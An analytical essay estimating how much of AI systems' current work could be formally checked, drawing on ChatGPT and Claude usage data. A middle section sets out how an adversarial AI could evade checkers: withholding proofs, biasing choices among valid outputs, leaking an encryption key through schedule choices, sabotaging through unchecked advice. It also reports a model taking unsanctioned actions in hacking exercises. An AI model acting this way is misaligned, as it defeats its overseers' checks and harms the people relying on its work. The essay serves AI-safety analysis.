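OpenAI uses a language model to sort a million consumer ChatGPT requests a month by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical guidance made up 28.1% of requests in September 2026, writing 21.4%, and images and other media 8.8%. Programming, mathematics and data analysis together made up 4.6%. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts information seeking at about one in five requests. The rest were self-expression or didn't fit any topic.

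*ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 67.8% of the sampled ChatGPT requests were unrelated to work. The sample excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026).

In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted chats and sessions with Cowork, its agent for office work, by what Claude produced. Explanations were the largest category at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work together accounted for about a sixth.

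Coding agents do a different mix of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The main activity was writing, fixing, testing or orchestrating code in 56% of sessions, and operating software, such as deploying a program or monitoring a system, in another 17%. It was planning or exploring in 14%, and data analysis or prose in 13%.

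Applying the four conditions gives a rough sorting:

| Kind of work | Checkable? | What a checker could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Completely | That a proof establishes its formal statement |
| Programming | Completely for some parts | That code meets its specification, where someone can write one |
| Data analysis | Partly | That the calculation is right, but not that the data and method suit the question |
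| Research | Partly | That proofs and calculations are right, but not that an experiment was worth doing |
| Computer use | Partly | That actions obey rules about access and spending, but not that they are wise |
| Writing | No | Only details such as length and format |
| Advice | No | Only facts that appear in a trusted table |

Even in mathematics, AI-written papers often come without a complete formal proof. Buzzard reports on Xena that a sign error led authors to retract three of the papers OpenAI released in October. None of the three had Lean code.

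In research, much of the work falls in the middle of this range. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions. A checker could confirm that an average is correct, but it couldn't detect that the AI system had left out twelve patients for a bad reason unless the specification said which patients to include.

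Verification was also a weak point in a study of the whole American economy. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had language models score 17,951 job tasks on how easily developers could train AI to do them. About 44% were physical tasks, which automatically scored zero. The models scored the rest on eight dimensions, and verification was among the lowest. The standard for verification was much looser than proof, since tasks that another AI model could grade also received credit. Data entry, proofreading and payroll ranked among the most trainable jobs because they are digital, follow rules and have results that are easy to check. Chief executives scored much lower, partly because people disagree about what counts as doing the job well.

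### A low and a high estimate

These usage figures allow a rough estimate of how much of AI's current work could be checked completely with today's tools, if people made the effort. It rests on the following assumptions:

- Of programming, mathematics and similar technical work, 10% could be checked completely in the low estimate and 50% in the high one.
- Of the sessions spent operating software, none could be checked in the low estimate and 25% in the high one.
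- Nothing else could be checked completely. Partly checkable work counts as zero.
- ChatGPT, Claude's chat products and Claude Code each count for a third of the total.

The 10% is a judgment, which assumes that people write full specifications only for self-contained parts, such as parsers, encoders and the core of Brooker's lock client. The 50% comes from SWE-bench, where about half the original tasks involve mathematical libraries, which is where Amrollahi and colleagues expect Lean to help most. That team's success rate in writing specifications, roughly 30%, lies between the two figures but may be optimistic, because at least one specification was incomplete.

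The 25% figure for operating software is a guess that a quarter of these sessions are routine enough for formal rules to cover everything that could go wrong.

| Product | Technical work | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT, consumer accounts | 4.6% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Claude chat and Cowork | about 17% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Claude Code | 56%, plus 17% operating software | 5.6% | 32% |
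| Average | | about 3% | about 14% |

For Claude Code, for example, the high estimate is 0.5 × 56% + 0.25 × 17%, or about 32%. The overall estimate is that people could completely check between 3% and 14% of the work.

The equal weights matter because none of these data sets shows how much each product contributes to the total. If coding agents did half of the work and the other two products a quarter each, the range would be 3% to 19%. A good reason to give agents more weight is that a ChatGPT request is a single prompt, whereas a typical Claude Code session has about four prompts, and Claude writes an average of 2,400 words in response to each.

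The estimates also depend on how companies classify conversations. The Decoder reports that coding made up 35% of Claude use in February 2026, about twice the share in the June index, which counted finished outputs. Using 35% would double the estimates for Claude chat and Cowork. Language models did the sorting at both companies, so the usage shares contain some error.

The largest uncertainty is the step from 10% to 50%, which better usage data wouldn't resolve. Someone would have to randomly sample a few hundred real programming requests, try to write a specification for each, and ask reviewers what the specifications missed.

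### What a system can do while every output passes

An AI system could still do harm by withholding work, even if a checker examined everything the system delivered. Completeness guarantees that every true claim has a certificate, but not that the system will hand it over. Suppose a company asks an AI system to prove 100 network programs free of memory errors, and it returns 97 proofs and says it couldn't find the other three. Those three programs may have bugs, or their proofs may be too hard to find. The system may also have found a weakness in one of them and be hiding it.

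The company can protect itself by keeping any program without a proof off the network. If the AI withholds proofs, the company then loses three programs but doesn't let a bad one through. It can also put the same request to a different AI system, since it can accept a valid proof from any source. These measures work less well when delay does damage, as when a hospital needs to fix a security hole that criminals are already using.

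A system can also choose among valid outputs. Suppose it schedules deliveries, and each day 1,024 schedules satisfy every rule. The checker accepts any of them, so the system could always pick one that puts a particular shop last. It could also use its choices to send a message. Picking one of 1,024 options conveys log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so 13 schedules could reveal a 128-bit encryption key to an outsider who sees them.

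A stricter specification can remove this freedom. For example, if the rules require the first valid schedule in a fixed order, only one answer is acceptable. The system then has to prove that no earlier schedule is valid, which can be much harder than showing that one schedule is valid. Programs leave far more choice than schedules, because countless programs compute the same function, and they can differ in how long they take to run and how easy they are to maintain.

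This freedom seems greatest when AI makes apps, websites, games and presentations, because they require many choices. These outputs rank highest in Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses usage data to rate how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations and translations rank lowest. Claude also decides more in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of 31 kinds of output. A blog post, for example, typically takes 13 rounds of discussion in chat but a single user prompt in Claude Code.

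Finally, a certificate covers only the finished product, not the actions the system takes while producing it. In Claude Code, each prompt leads to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. An agent with internet access could produce a correct proof and attack another company's server in the same session. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of this kind in UK AISI's hacking exercises.

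The remedy is to do the work in a sandbox and let out only the certificate. This is practical for mathematics and most proofs about programs, since the system can find the proofs without outside contact. It doesn't work for tasks such as booking a flight or repairing a live database, which require the system to act outside the sandbox. The sandbox also becomes part of the trusted base.

### Share of tasks and share of risk

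Checking 14% of the work doesn't remove 14% of the danger. Suppose that a share c of tasks is checkable, and that without checks a checkable task would do r times as much expected harm as an uncheckable one. Complete checking of those tasks would then remove the following share of the total harm:

c·r / (c·r + 1 − c).

With c = 14%, this is 1.6% if r = 1/10 and 62% if r = 10. r therefore matters much more than the difference between the low and high estimates.

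There are good reasons to think r is small. Much of the uncheckable work influences important decisions. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 21.6% of Americans' work requests concern decisions and another 9.0% ask for advice, while 6.7% are computer tasks. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that people in the United States had agreed to share, and found that health was the largest subject, at about one in ten. An adversarial system could sabotage safety research by recommending the wrong experiment, and no specification would forbid that.

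The formula also treats the harm from each kind of task as fixed. That is reasonable for accidents, but an adversarial AI that can detect that its code is being checked can do damage by giving bad advice instead. It needs only one unchecked task with serious consequences, just as one untested input is enough to hide a planted bug.

On the other hand, some checkable software makes other work safer. Encryption, operating-system kernels and sandboxes are small, and their specifications are often fairly clear. If the software that confines an AI agent has no holes, the agent can do less harm in all its tasks, including those nobody can check. The formula doesn't count this benefit. A company that can verify only 3% of its AI-written code would therefore do best to start with the code that limits damage from the rest.

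### Cheaper proofs and the work of reading specifications

Complete checking may cover more of frontier AI's work as it comes to require less effort. Brooker's lock client took less human time than writing an ordinary first version would have taken two years earlier. Butcher finds that agents working in Lean need fewer tokens and far fewer rounds of debugging, because the language rejects many mistakes immediately. If proofs also save programmers time, programmers will adopt them even without any interest in AI safety.

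Better tools and libraries also help. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), de Moura says that a third Lean checker, with a proof of its own, is on the way. As Mathlib gains definitions, fewer theorems will require people to read thousands of new lines to judge their statements.

Demand for checking is also rising, because people can no longer read everything that AI systems produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading all their agents' output would take even non-technical staff half the work week.

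With a 40-hour week, that is 20 hours of reading. Reading specifications instead would take employees about 46 minutes at the verification farm's ratio of one line to 26, and almost 16 hours at VeriContest's ratio of 26 lines to 33. Both figures optimistically assume that a line of specification takes no longer to read than a line of ordinary output. Much of what non-technical staff ask for, such as reports and emails, can't have a specification.

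The main reason to expect coverage to stall is that people still have to judge whether a specification leaves out anything important, even if AI can produce proofs with almost no effort. As proofs take less effort, this judgment makes up more of the total work.

The mix of work also limits how much the completely checkable share can grow. Even if every technical request and every session of operating software in the estimate were completely checkable, that share would average only about 31% over the three products, and for ChatGPT it would be 4.6%. Better provers can't raise that limit, because the remaining requests are for things like advice, prose and pictures.

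So far, the mix has been moving away from checkable work. Programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% of ChatGPT use in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. Some of this work has probably moved to coding agents, which the data exclude, but use of Claude Code has shifted in the same direction. Between October 2025 and April 2026, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20%.

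Both cases can be right, because they concern different quantities. The amount of verified software and mathematics will probably grow quickly, since proofs are getting easier to produce and people have strong reasons to want them. But its share of everything AI does may hardly change, or even fall, if AI takes on advice, management and other work without specifications even faster.
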